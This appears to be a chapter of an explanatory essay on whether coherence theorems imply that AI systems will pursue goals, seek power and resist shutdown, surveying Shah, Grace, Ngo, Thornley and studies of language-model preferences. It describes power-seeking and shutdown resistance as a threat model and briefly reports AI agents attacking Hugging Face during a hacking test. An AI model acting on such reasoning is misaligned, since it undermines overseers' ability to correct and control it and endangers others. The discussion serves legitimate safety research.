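Hill proposes looking at which options the investor keeps open before her final choice, as a committee does when it shortlists candidates. Suppose G pays only $9 million if performance is bad, and the investor judges each asset by its worst expected value over the probabilities she considers possible. If she is sure the company will report whether performance is bad, she can discard G now, because F will be better whatever it reports. If she thinks it might report nothing, she should keep both. Hill offers this to show that choices could in principle reveal someone's decision tree, and leaves practical methods to later research.

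## Does coherence rule out any behaviour by an AI agent?

Hill's investor looked inconsistent until we asked what she expected to learn, so we may need to know a lot about an agent before we can call it incoherent. Some AI researchers have nevertheless used coherence to draw conclusions about future agents. They argue that capable AI systems will come to maximise expected utility, because others can exploit agents that don't, and that such systems will pursue goals in dangerous ways.

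### From avoiding losses to pursuing goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that an AI system has to maximise expected utility if it is to avoid losing resources for nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, later made similar arguments widely known. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the reasoning in roughly five steps, without endorsing it:

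1. Whatever an agent cares about, it does best by giving outcomes consistent values and maximising their expected total. Otherwise there are situations in which it will choose something worse by its own standards.
2. Advanced AI systems will tend to avoid such choices, because their makers, their competitors and their own efforts will all have given them reason to choose well.
3. Advanced AI systems will therefore roughly maximise expected utility, at least until further consistency isn't worth the cost.
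4. Maximising expected utility is much the same as pursuing goals.
5. A highly intelligent agent with goals is dangerous, because its goals may differ from ours and it will probably be better than us at achieving them.

Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve once someone has switched you off. People who accept the argument therefore expect advanced AI systems to seek power and resist being shut down. They also don't expect us to catch these systems making mistakes, because an agent much cleverer than we are could presumably notice any inconsistency that we could.

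### Shah's objection

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued against the fourth step in 2018, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Any rule for choosing maximises some utility function over complete histories, as we showed by counting steps. So we can't infer that an AI system has goals just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action labelled "A", and an agent with a random policy. Each maximises some utility function, and there is no particular way to exploit any of them, but none seems to be trying to achieve anything. Shah thinks such an agent could even be intelligent in principle, knowing exactly how to bring about different results but never acting on that knowledge.

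Suppose a robot's program makes it twitch until its battery runs out. We could give it a point for each step at which it follows its program, or a point for each twitch. Both utility functions fit what it does while the battery lasts. When the battery runs low, the points for twitching would give it a reason to find a charger and to stop anyone from unplugging it. The points for following the program wouldn't, because the program doesn't include looking for a charger. The robot walks past the charger, so only the harmless function, which rewards following the program, fits it. Someone might confuse the two functions and worry that a clever robot that wants to twitch would be dangerous because it would take control of resources to keep twitching.

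Shah makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to disaster. A utility function meant to assign 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest might wrongly assign 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe. That small error would not be disastrous. The fear makes more sense if the system has a goal and its makers got that goal slightly wrong.

He also asks us to imagine an AI system that can predict everything with certainty. It has no use for probabilities, so most of the axioms of expected utility theory no longer matter, leaving little more than transitivity. If the argument for danger worked in general, it should work here too. But it would be astonishing if we could infer that a machine will take over the world just because its preferences are transitive.

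Shah thinks people will probably build AI systems with goals, but he claims we have to argue for this from facts about how people build AI and what they want it for. He has since become more inclined to expect powerful systems with goals, because he now gives deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by rewarding them for good results, a better chance of producing general intelligence.

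### Were outcomes always meant to be coarse?

The people who made the argument presumably didn't have complete histories in mind. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, describes an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Yudkowsky uses a trip like this as an example of incoherence. If the agent cares only about where it is and how much money it has, it has spent $150 to end up where it started. But if outcomes are complete histories, the agent may prefer making the round trip to staying in San Francisco and keeping the money.

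Some defenders of coherence arguments say that the second reading is trivial and that we should ignore it. The theorems become interesting once we specify an agent's resources and what it uses them to achieve. Limited resources are everywhere, and even a bacterium searching for food has to use its energy efficiently. If we take food and energy as its outcomes, the theory makes a falsifiable prediction about how it swims.

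Shah accepts this, because we know what a bacterium needs. He objects to the abstract argument, which assumes only that the agent is intelligent. The theorem applies equally well whether the outcomes are places, sums of money or complete histories. If we assume that an AI system will care about coarse outcomes, we are relying on an intuition about what it will want, and the theorem doesn't support that intuition.

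It is also hard to say how coarse the outcomes should be. If an outcome is just the state of the world at a single moment, it leaves out things that a coherent agent can care about. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in any one year may not show whether she has succeeded, because the records from earlier years may be lost or false. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

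A defender can allow for these cases by letting outcomes cover longer stretches of time, as long as those stretches lie in the future. The author can then want a thousand years of readers and still have no reason to pay for a pointless round trip. But this doesn't help with an agent that cares about its present action for its own sake, such as someone who won't tell a lie whatever the consequences. The defender would have to assume that AI systems won't have strong preferences of that kind.

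Another problem is that the traveller never returns to quite the same state, because it is older and remembers the trip. We ignore these differences because they don't matter to us, but as Ngo points out, no theorem rules out an agent that cares enormously about them.

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, suggested treating two histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents, such as evolution or a company training an AI system, is likely to distinguish between them. This way of grouping histories doesn't rely only on human concerns. Nobody is likely to care which random pattern a robot twitches in, so all these patterns count as the same outcome, and no utility function can rank the robot's actual pattern above the others.

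However, the robot can still maximise a utility function, since we can give the same high utility to the whole group of patterns. Wei Dai's proposal constrains the traveller more, because someone is likely to care about the $150. But it requires us to know what the people and processes that produce AI systems care about. Ngo replied that coherence doesn't add much if we argue from facts like these.

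### Does training make AI systems care about results?

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2026 and said that Shah's objection had missed the point. He argued that when developers reward AI systems for later results, training eliminates strategies that run in circles because they do badly. It would also eliminate a system that preferred running in circles, even if its preferences over complete histories were consistent. He thinks natural selection has done something similar to animals, which in daily life mostly behave as though they rank what they want.

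This seems to give us a good reason to expect coarse outcomes. If a developer rewards an agent for being in San Francisco with as much money as possible, the agent earns more by staying there than by going round through San Jose and Berkeley. But as one reply to Yudkowsky pointed out, the argument now makes two claims, first that training will make AI systems care about results, and second that capable agents that care about results will pursue them coherently. Shah's objection was that the second claim is not enough without the first.

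The first part also depends on what the developer rewards. If the developer rewards the agent for reaching San Francisco and travel doesn't reduce that reward, training may not remove the detour.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Yudkowsky cited this attack, which is evidence that training can produce agents that work effectively towards a result. But an agent can be effective at one long task and still choose inconsistently between different tasks, so the attack is weaker evidence about whether the agents' preferences are coherent overall.

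Competition might have the same effect as training. In an example from the discussion that followed, a class of schoolchildren runs a pretend stock market. The children want the prices to match their favourite funny numbers and don't care about ending up with the most money, so they pass up easy profits. A defender of coherence replied that these children would soon run out of money, and that anyone who traded coherently would then dominate the market. That is right if somebody in the class is trying to make money, but otherwise there may be no one to take the profits.

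### What would coherence mean for a real agent?

Ngo thinks the argument has a more basic problem. The standard theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, concerns preferences at a single time between lotteries whose probabilities the agent knows. A real agent acts repeatedly, has incomplete information and may change what it wants, so we need a new definition of coherence before we can apply the theorem to it.

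Even with coarse outcomes, we can excuse an agent's behaviour in other ways. If it is indifferent between all outcomes, nothing it does can conflict with its preferences. It may also have strange beliefs. The traveller, for example, might want only money and expect someone to give it $1,000 when it gets back to San Francisco. We could require the agent to have reasonable beliefs and limit how often it can be indifferent, but we would then be relying on our own judgement about which beliefs are reasonable and where to set the limit.

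In a comment on Grace's post, Ngo compares utility to the "health points" in computer games. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about why it is good to have more of them. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but we don't know what it would mean for a person to have a certain number of health points. He thinks expected utility has much the same problem when applied to real agents. His objection to the claim that agents with goals tend to become expected utility maximisers is that nobody knows what it means, more than that it is false.

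Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI safety, replied that health points could still be very useful. He argued that if we discovered that similar injuries always took away similar numbers of points, and that doctors could use the points to decide whom to treat first, we would have learned a great deal, even if we could not define "damage". Ngo agreed that the points would help doctors set priorities, but thought they would be a bad guide to designing an artificial liver.

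So it matters what we want to use the theory for. A rough idea of utility may be enough to predict that a capable trading program won't keep buying back the same share at a loss. Some people have drawn a much stronger conclusion, that the only way to influence a highly intelligent AI system is to change its utility function, because mathematics determines everything else about how it will act. To support that conclusion, we would need to know what the system's utility function is and how its design produces it, and Ngo's objection seems decisive against it.

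### Pressure on agents that already have preferences

Grace thinks that Shah's objection relies too heavily on what is logically possible. Even if coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, it could make some behaviours more likely than others. The title of Shah's essay originally blurred this distinction by using the word "imply". Rob Bensinger suggested "entail" instead, because people often use "imply" for evidence that falls short of proof, and the title now uses "entail".

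Grace also argues that we can't tell whether an agent is coherent just by finding a utility function that fits what it does. We have to know what it prefers. She imagines two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy there. The other is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both couples are behaving the same way, but we expect the second to drive off once they settle their disagreement.

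She also describes a case closer to AI, in which a shopping assistant signs you up for a gym at $5 a week. It upgrades you to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You end up paying $6 for less than you had at $5. We could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals, but if it only wants you to have a good membership and more money, its choices frustrate its own preferences and it has a reason to choose differently.

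We found that the naive chooser was inconsistent by asking what it preferred at each stage. Grace relies on the mechanisms inside an AI system for the same kind of evidence. But she admits that it isn't clear which parts of a mechanism count as preferences, and suggests looking for something that tends to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances. Ngo points out that this relies on the agent's behaviour again.

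Grace expects that agents that become more coherent will usually keep preferences close to their original ones. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a passion for one particular sequence of trades. It will also waste less, as a company would if it stopped alternating between chief executives who undo each other's work. She concludes that more coherent agents will generally pursue their goals more effectively, and that few will end up like the twitching robot.

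A different agent values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Grace agrees that the agent's own preferences give it no reason to change, because "a red ball on Tuesday" can be a separate outcome. But suppose its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball on Monday and finds on Tuesday that the agent has bought one for $15. The owner then has a reason to change the agent. Redescribing the outcomes shows only that the agent is consistent by its own standards, which its owner may not share.

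It is unclear how strong this pressure is. AI Impacts suggests that an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, wants to fix it, and can change its own preferences. An agent that lost money in a circle of trades might not want to fix anything, because it liked every trade along the way and might conclude that the loss is fine. Grace notes that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. An agent might also find an easy way to block one money pump without changing its preferences.

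Shah and Grace turned out to agree about most of this. Grace distinguished agents that weakly have goals, which sometimes take some account of outcomes, from agents that strongly have goals, which pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. She had argued that coherence moves agents from weakly having goals towards strongly having them. Shah found that argument reasonable, but doubted that intelligence by itself leads an agent to have goals even weakly. He questioned, for example, whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

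Similarly, Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, accepted in a review of Shah's essay that coherence theorems don't imply goals, but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed they did. Kosoy read him as saying that expected utility theory is the right way to model an agent if we assume it has goals. Kosoy thought that even this claim isn't very informative without further restrictions on the utility function, and that researchers should look for better assumptions for studying agents with goals.

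Kosoy disagreed mainly about what to do next. The essay had suggested trying to build AI systems without goals, but Kosoy thinks we will probably need powerful systems with goals to protect us from other dangerous systems. Shah mentioned Google Maps as a system that makes plans without trying to gain power. Kosoy replied that Google Maps uses a model of the world that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would build its own and discover that power is useful. Shah has since said that he doesn't think avoiding goals altogether is the best way to make AI safe.

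### Can an agent avoid exploitation without maximising?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first step of the argument in 2023. Writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, he argued that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. He went through the theorems that people usually cite:

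| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it doesn't support the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Similar results for other versions of the theory | The same |
| Dutch book theorems | Agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They concern beliefs, not preferences |
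| Cox | Beliefs that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | The same |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for suitable probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Money-pump arguments connect the axioms with losses, but they rely on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley concentrates on completeness, which requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose Clara can have a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

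Clara's preferences allow her to lose money for nothing, but they don't force her to. Suppose she starts with the egg and swaps it for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg. She could then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she doesn't prefer the album to that either, and she would have lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she then can't accept the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album.

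He also argues that this policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because she likes it less than A, so she has to take C. Taking C goes against her preferences only if she likes it less than B. But then she would like both less than A, and she would not have turned A down if she had looked ahead.

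The policy needs a small addition. Clara should also avoid settling for an option when a plan still open to her leads to something she likes more. Suppose she can swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. If she keeps the egg at the start, she ends up with less than she could have had. The original rule allows this, because she hasn't chosen anything worse than an option she previously turned down. With both rules, she can make the two swaps and gain the dollar.

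Clara's policy violates separability. It would let her swap the album for the egg minus a dollar if someone had given her the album, but not after she has given up the egg. Gustafsson defends his money pump for completeness on the grounds that rationality requires separability. Thornley replies that this isn't enough to predict what AI systems will do. We would have to show that capable systems will in fact ignore the options they have passed up, and Clara's policy gives them a good reason not to.

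Critics objected that Clara seems to behave just like someone with complete preferences. Once she has swapped the egg for the album, she acts as if the album were at least as good as the egg. If decision theory is only about behaviour, they said, it doesn't matter whether she had this preference all along or made up her mind as she went.

Thornley answered with the example of an agent that pays to swap ice creams in a circle. We might expect the agent to change its behaviour if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades. So we can't use a coherence argument to predict what it will do until we have said what its preferences are about. Once we have said that Clara's preferences are about eggs, albums and dollars, we can also observe that an extra dollar doesn't determine which option she chooses.

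Making outcomes coarser answers Shah's objection but not Thornley's. Shah's objection is that if outcomes are complete histories, every agent maximises some utility function, so there are no non-maximisers to exploit. Thornley keeps outcomes coarse, as defenders of the argument want, and still finds an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility and that nobody can exploit.

Other critics thought Thornley's title was misleading, since the theorems exist and do concern a kind of coherence. One of them pointed out that an AI system could violate the axioms in some tiny matter that never comes up and still be just as dangerous. Thornley replied that his objection is different, because Clara is safe from exploitation whatever offers she receives. However, her policy requires her to remember what she has turned down, and an agent with limited memory might do better to settle on a complete ranking.

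Clara's preferences needn't make her harmless, either. She could have a gap between eggs and albums and still do anything to get more of both. Whether a gap makes an agent safer depends on which options it is between. In 2024 Thornley proposed training AI systems to have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, so that they wouldn't give anything up to prevent shutdown.

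## What would make coherence informative about real AI systems?

Any decision rule maximises some utility function over complete histories, so calling an AI system coherent tells us something only if we restrict what its utilities may depend on. In reinforcement learning, the usual kind of reward does not depend on the past. Researchers who study language models instead fix a list of outcomes in advance and test whether a model ranks them consistently.

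### Rewards that ignore the past

A Markov reward depends only on the present state, the agent's action and, in some versions, the next state. The agent maximises its total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. If two histories lead to the same state, the same action earns the same reward after both.

Suppose a robot has a left button and a right button, and pressing them changes nothing, so there is only one state. The robot presses left, right, left, right, and so on. If each left press earns x and each right press earns y, four presses earn

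2x + 2y.

If each left press earns x and each right press earns y, pressing left four times earns 4x and pressing right four times earns 4y. Alternating earns halfway between the two, so it can't be better than both. If x equals y, every sequence earns the same. A reward over whole histories can make alternating the single best rule, for example by giving a point if the first press is left and another for each later press that differs from the one before.

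This restriction works much like separability. In the second Allais tree, a resolute chooser gambles after a white ball because it announced that it would. Without the announcement, it might take the sure money. If the state includes the white ball and the two options but not the announcement, no Markov reward makes its rule better than all others.

But a Markov reward can still explain Shah's twitching robot, by giving a point for each twitch, and an agent that always takes the action labelled "A". It can't capture the musician's wish to have played the whole song unless the state records what he has played so far. So the restriction rules out some sensible aims while still allowing some aimless behaviour.

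In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of sequences of states and actions. A policy here is a rule that chooses an action based only on the current state. For each kind, they proved that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

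In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In another, it should take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. We can see why the second task fails by supposing that the agent visits two rooms in turn, whatever it does. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the first room, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards in the second.

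| Policy | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1, then action 2 | Yes | a₁ + b₂ |
| Action 2, then action 1 | Yes | a₂ + b₁ |
| Action 1 in both rooms | No | a₁ + b₁ |
| Action 2 in both rooms | No | a₂ + b₂ |

The two acceptable policies earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones. So if both acceptable policies are the best available, both unacceptable ones are just as good.

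These examples aren't rare. When Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random for small environments, they found in nearly every setting that some of the sets fitted no Markov reward. But someone watching an agent usually sees only one policy, and a Markov reward can easily fit a single policy by giving a point for each step that follows it. Every other policy then scores lower, except those that differ only in states the agent never reaches. The theorem is therefore a useful test of an agent only when we also know how it ranks policies it doesn't follow.

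### Remembering a few steps

A reward that depends on a fixed number of recent steps falls between a Markov reward and a reward over whole histories. A window of two steps, the present one and the one before, is enough for the robot that alternates. It isn't enough for a robot that repeats left, left, right, because that robot sometimes follows a left press with another left and sometimes with a right. With a window of three steps, we can reward it for pressing right after two lefts and left otherwise.

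We can count how much each restriction rules out. Over ten presses, a full rule must specify a button for each of the 1,023 possible histories of earlier presses, including the empty one. Suppose the robot expects to keep pressing indefinitely, so its best choice never depends on how many presses remain.

| What the reward may depend on | Rules it can make uniquely best |
|---|---|
| The present press | 2 |
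| The present press and the two before it | 128 |
| The whole history | 2¹⁰²³, which is all of them |

Coherence therefore rules out more behaviour when the reward's window is short, and nothing once the window covers the whole task. But a reward with a short window can't depend on anything that happened before it. If a customer asks an assistant at the start of a long task not to phone her, a reward with a three-step window can't penalise a call an hour later for breaking that request.

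Reward machines avoid this by keeping a small memory. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states, moves between them as events occur, and can give a different reward in each. It could switch to a "don't phone" state after the customer's request and stay there until the task ends. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), these machines can express every Markov reward and some rewards that depend on history, but not rewards that require counting how many times the agent has reached a state. A fixed amount of memory can't hold a count that may grow without limit.

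Researchers disagree about how much of the history a reward should depend on. Abel and colleagues focus on Markov rewards partly because they are standard, and partly because learning from whole histories gets much harder as the histories get longer. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) argues that tasks that depend on history may be the norm in practice.

These restrictions all depend on what we count as a state. If we add the robot's last press to the state, alternating fits a Markov reward after all. If we add the whole history, any reward over histories becomes a Markov reward. Redescribing the states has the same effect as redescribing the outcomes, so we have to settle the states before we look at the behaviour.

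We also can't assume that an agent cares about the past just because its actions depend on the past. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) uses a standard model of language-model agents, in which the reward depends on the true state, such as the contents of a database and what the user wants. The agent sees only messages and tool outputs, so it has to infer the state from the conversation so far. If it asks for a customer's name once and not again, it is using the past as evidence, which is compatible with a Markov reward.

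### Ranking a fixed list of outcomes

We can't tell what a trained model prefers from the reward its developer used. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure models' preferences directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times and in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

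They then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The formula fits only if a model's answers to different questions agree with one another. Mazeika and colleagues found that it predicted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

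The models could have failed this test. If a model settled each comparison by tossing a coin, a quarter of the triples would be cycles. A low rate of cycles is informative because the researchers fixed the descriptions in advance. The kayak counts as the same outcome whether the alternative is a parrot or a cure for a disease. If we instead labelled each outcome with its alternative, as we did for Maurice's holidays, the 500 outcomes would become 249,500. Each would appear in only one comparison, so the answers could not form a cycle.

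Passing still doesn't show that a model has goals. A model that always chose the alphabetically first description would also have no cycles. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added lotteries, and found that the value larger models placed on a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. An alphabetical rule would probably fail that test.

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and they only stated preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including newer ones such as GPT 5.4, and made them begin the task they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting words or inventing metaphors. Most chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. Cycles were again rarer in more capable models. But Wang and colleagues cite a study by Yamin and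 others that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

### Order, wording and context

Some models keep choosing option A, or option B, regardless of which outcome it contains. Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference, because averaging over both orders turns it into an even split. They support this by showing that the averaging helps their utilities predict other choices, but it could also hide inconsistent choices. One could check by adding a dollar to one of the outcomes. An indifferent model should then choose that outcome in either position. A model that still chooses by position is either giving up the dollar to choose a particular letter or has no settled preference between the outcomes.

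Superficial changes to the questions had little effect on the preferences. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, relabelled the options and put the questions after long passages of unrelated software code. In the two models they checked, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, made a larger change by asking five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task at all. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average, 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

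The rates at which models traded one outcome for another were even less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. In the news article, the Reddit post and the version with no task, it did so for none of them.

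Someone could defend the models as coherent by treating "a life saved, in a school essay" and "a life saved, in a news article" as different outcomes. There is some reason to do this, because a model writing an essay may be guessing what its user wants to say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate such guesses from changes in the model's own preferences. But if each context has its own utilities, a safety test in one context no longer predicts what the model will choose in another, and if every prompt counts as a new context, the utilities predict nothing.

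We face the same decision with shopping. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models chose a premium product 248 per cent more often when buying a special treat than when making a normal purchase. Paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised premium choices by 36 per cent. A treat may well be a different outcome from an ordinary purchase. It is harder to say this about the gift card purchase, unless the buyer couldn't have spent the card on anything else.

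*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains inconsistent answers by supposing that one model contains several rankings. Suppose a model answers each question from one of three rankings, chosen at random:

- A > B > C
- B > C > A
- C > A > B

If a model picks at random, with equal probability, from the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B each time it chooses, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, although every ranking is consistent. No single ranking can contain more than two of those three preferences, so under any mixture of rankings the three probabilities add up to at most 2. If a model made each of the three choices 90 per cent of the time, the probabilities would add up to 2.7, and no mixture of rankings could explain its behaviour.

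A stricter formula is easier to violate. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether models' valuations fit one stable utility measured in dollars. If a model values one laptop at $900 and another at $700, for instance, it should ask for $200 to accept the second instead of the first. The paper concludes that the models' judgments are not self-consistent.

### From ranking outcomes to acting

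Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Their fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. They then asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome to work done for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

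The models could have done better work, because telling them to make an effort produced the preferred version 76.8 per cent of the time. They also responded to the sponsor, doing worse work when it promised to fund something harmful. A model's ranking can therefore be consistent and still have no detectable effect on how well it works, which makes it risky to predict an agent's behaviour over a long task from a fitted utility function.

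Mazeika and colleagues did include some questions about time. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts after delays of one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Suppose an agent divides each payment by 1 + 0.1n, where n is the delay in months:

| When it must choose | $1,000 sooner | $1,200 three months later |
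|---|---|---|
| When the first payment is due | 1,000 | 923 |
| A year before the first payment | 455 | 480 |

Like the present-biased agent described earlier, this one plans to wait and then takes the smaller payment. Mazeika and colleagues always offered the $1,000 immediately, so their results can't show whether GPT-4o would reverse a plan like this.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a task with 20 steps. At each step, an agent can take one point and stop, or wait. If it waits to the end, it gets two points. Suppose the agent cares only about points and prefers to get them sooner. The two points get closer with each step, while the single point is always available immediately. So if waiting was worthwhile at the first step, it is worthwhile at every later step, whether the agent discounts hyperbolically or at a steady rate. An agent that stops at step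 12 could have had the same point 11 steps earlier.

Randomness is a better explanation for this than a utility function that values stopping at step 12, because the experimenters have already fixed the rewards. An agent that looks reliable at each step can still be unreliable over the whole task. For example, if it waits with a probability of 97 per cent at each step, it has about a 46 per cent chance of giving up before the end.

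Repeating the whole task would help detect randomness, but it wouldn't test dynamic consistency. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) defines consistency as similarity between independent runs of the same task. An agent that made the same plan every time and always abandoned it at the same point would be perfectly consistent by this definition.

Researchers can stop a language model agent halfway through a task and continue from the same point twice, once with its original plan in the conversation and once without it, keeping everything else the agent has learned. This test would be impossible with people. If the agent follows the plan only when the plan is visible, the plan affects its choice. To find out whether the agent is resolute or has come to prefer the planned result, researchers would also have to ask how it now ranks the remaining outcomes. Given Zhou and Ackerman's results,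 they should check that its answers predict what it does.
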